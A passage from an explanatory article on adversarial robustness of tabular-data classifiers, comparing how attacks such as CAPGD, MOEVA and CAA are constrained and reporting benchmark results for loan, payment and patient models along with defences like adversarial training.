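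Suppose every number is scaled to run from 0 to 1 over its observed range, and every category is one-hot encoded. Changing a loan's purpose from "car" to "home" changes two columns by 1 each, a Euclidean distance of √2, or about 1.41. A distance limit of 0.5 forbids this change, but if incomes range from £0 to £200,000, it allows an applicant's income to change from £50,000 to £150,000. If 11 purposes are instead numbered evenly from 0 to 1, neighbouring purposes are 0.1 apart and the first and last are 1 apart, even though their order is arbitrary.

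People can judge whether two pictures look alike, but they have no similar test for two rows of a table. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) proposes a statistical standard. The attack uses a neural network to compress each record into a short list of numbers, alters the list, and rebuilds a record from it. The attack counts as successful only if the rebuilt record is statistically indistinguishable from ordinary data. This standard can catch an odd combination of age and income, but it may miss a total that is wrong by £10, because the record can still look typical.

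A third option is to measure the effort or money a change requires from the attacker. *CaFA* (2025) is designed to change few features, and by small amounts, to save the attacker effort. A lender might instead count the money an applicant would have to spend or forgo. Each measure defines a different feasible set, so a model can look robust under one and fragile under another.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

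Some recent studies, including that of Rajhans and Khawarev, still leave out rules that relate features to each other. For tables without written rules, CaFA mines the rules from the data. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes how CaFA first alters each feature according to its type. A solver then checks the record and, if the record breaks a rule, lets certain features change until the record complies.

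Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much the handling of rules matters by running ten steps of CAPGD against a small neural network, with an L-infinity limit of 0.1. The table gives the number of valid records that changed the network's prediction, averaged over three runs.

| Handling of the rules | Loans | Online payments | Simulated card payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard invalid records after the attack | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
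| Repair after every step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| Repair, and change only what the attacker controls | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13.0 |

Running an ordinary attack and discarding the invalid results would have made the loan model look safe. For online payments, most of the danger disappeared when the attacker could not change the payment company's internal data.

The same restriction produced more successes on loans, which is odd because it can only shrink the feasible set. Without the restriction, the attack changed about 2,830 predictions, but only 73% of those records were valid. The repair restored only the instalment formula, so records could still break other rules. The restriction probably prevented some of these violations by freezing features that appear in those rules.

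The limit of 0.1 also prevented the attack on payments from changing any category. The chosen option's column can fall only to 0.9 and the others can rise only to 0.1, so the repair, which picks the largest value, always returns the original category. For loans, the published procedure overwrites the instalment after enforcing the limit and doesn't check the limit again, so some of the successes may exceed it, as the £9,600 total did.

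Adversarial training helps on some tables. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) found that it raised TabTransformer's accuracy on loans under CAA from 7.9% to 70.3%. But this accuracy covers only one class, so a model that rejected every applicant would score 100%. After adversarial training, TabNet scored 0.0% on unaltered loans and 98.4% on unaltered patient records, so it may have given nearly every record in each table the same label.

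In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked TabPFNv2 and TabICL with CAA. Both networks are pretrained on synthetic tables, then classify new records by comparing them with labelled examples supplied as context. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack.

| Model | Loans | Web addresses | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
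| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |

The search still strengthens attacks on these newer models. On web address data, TabICL's accuracy was 82.9% under CAPGD alone and 20.2% when MOEVA was added. As a defence, the team replaced part of the context with correctly labelled adversarial examples, which raised one model's accuracy under attack on loan data from 9.9% to 41.2%.

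The two tree models have no useful gradient, so for them CAA amounts to MOEVA alone. Under this attack, the random forest was the more accurate of the two on loans, at 27.5%. It classified only 6.5% of the records correctly when Djilani and colleagues tested it on records that CAA had altered to fool VIME. MOEVA had therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 21% of the loans.
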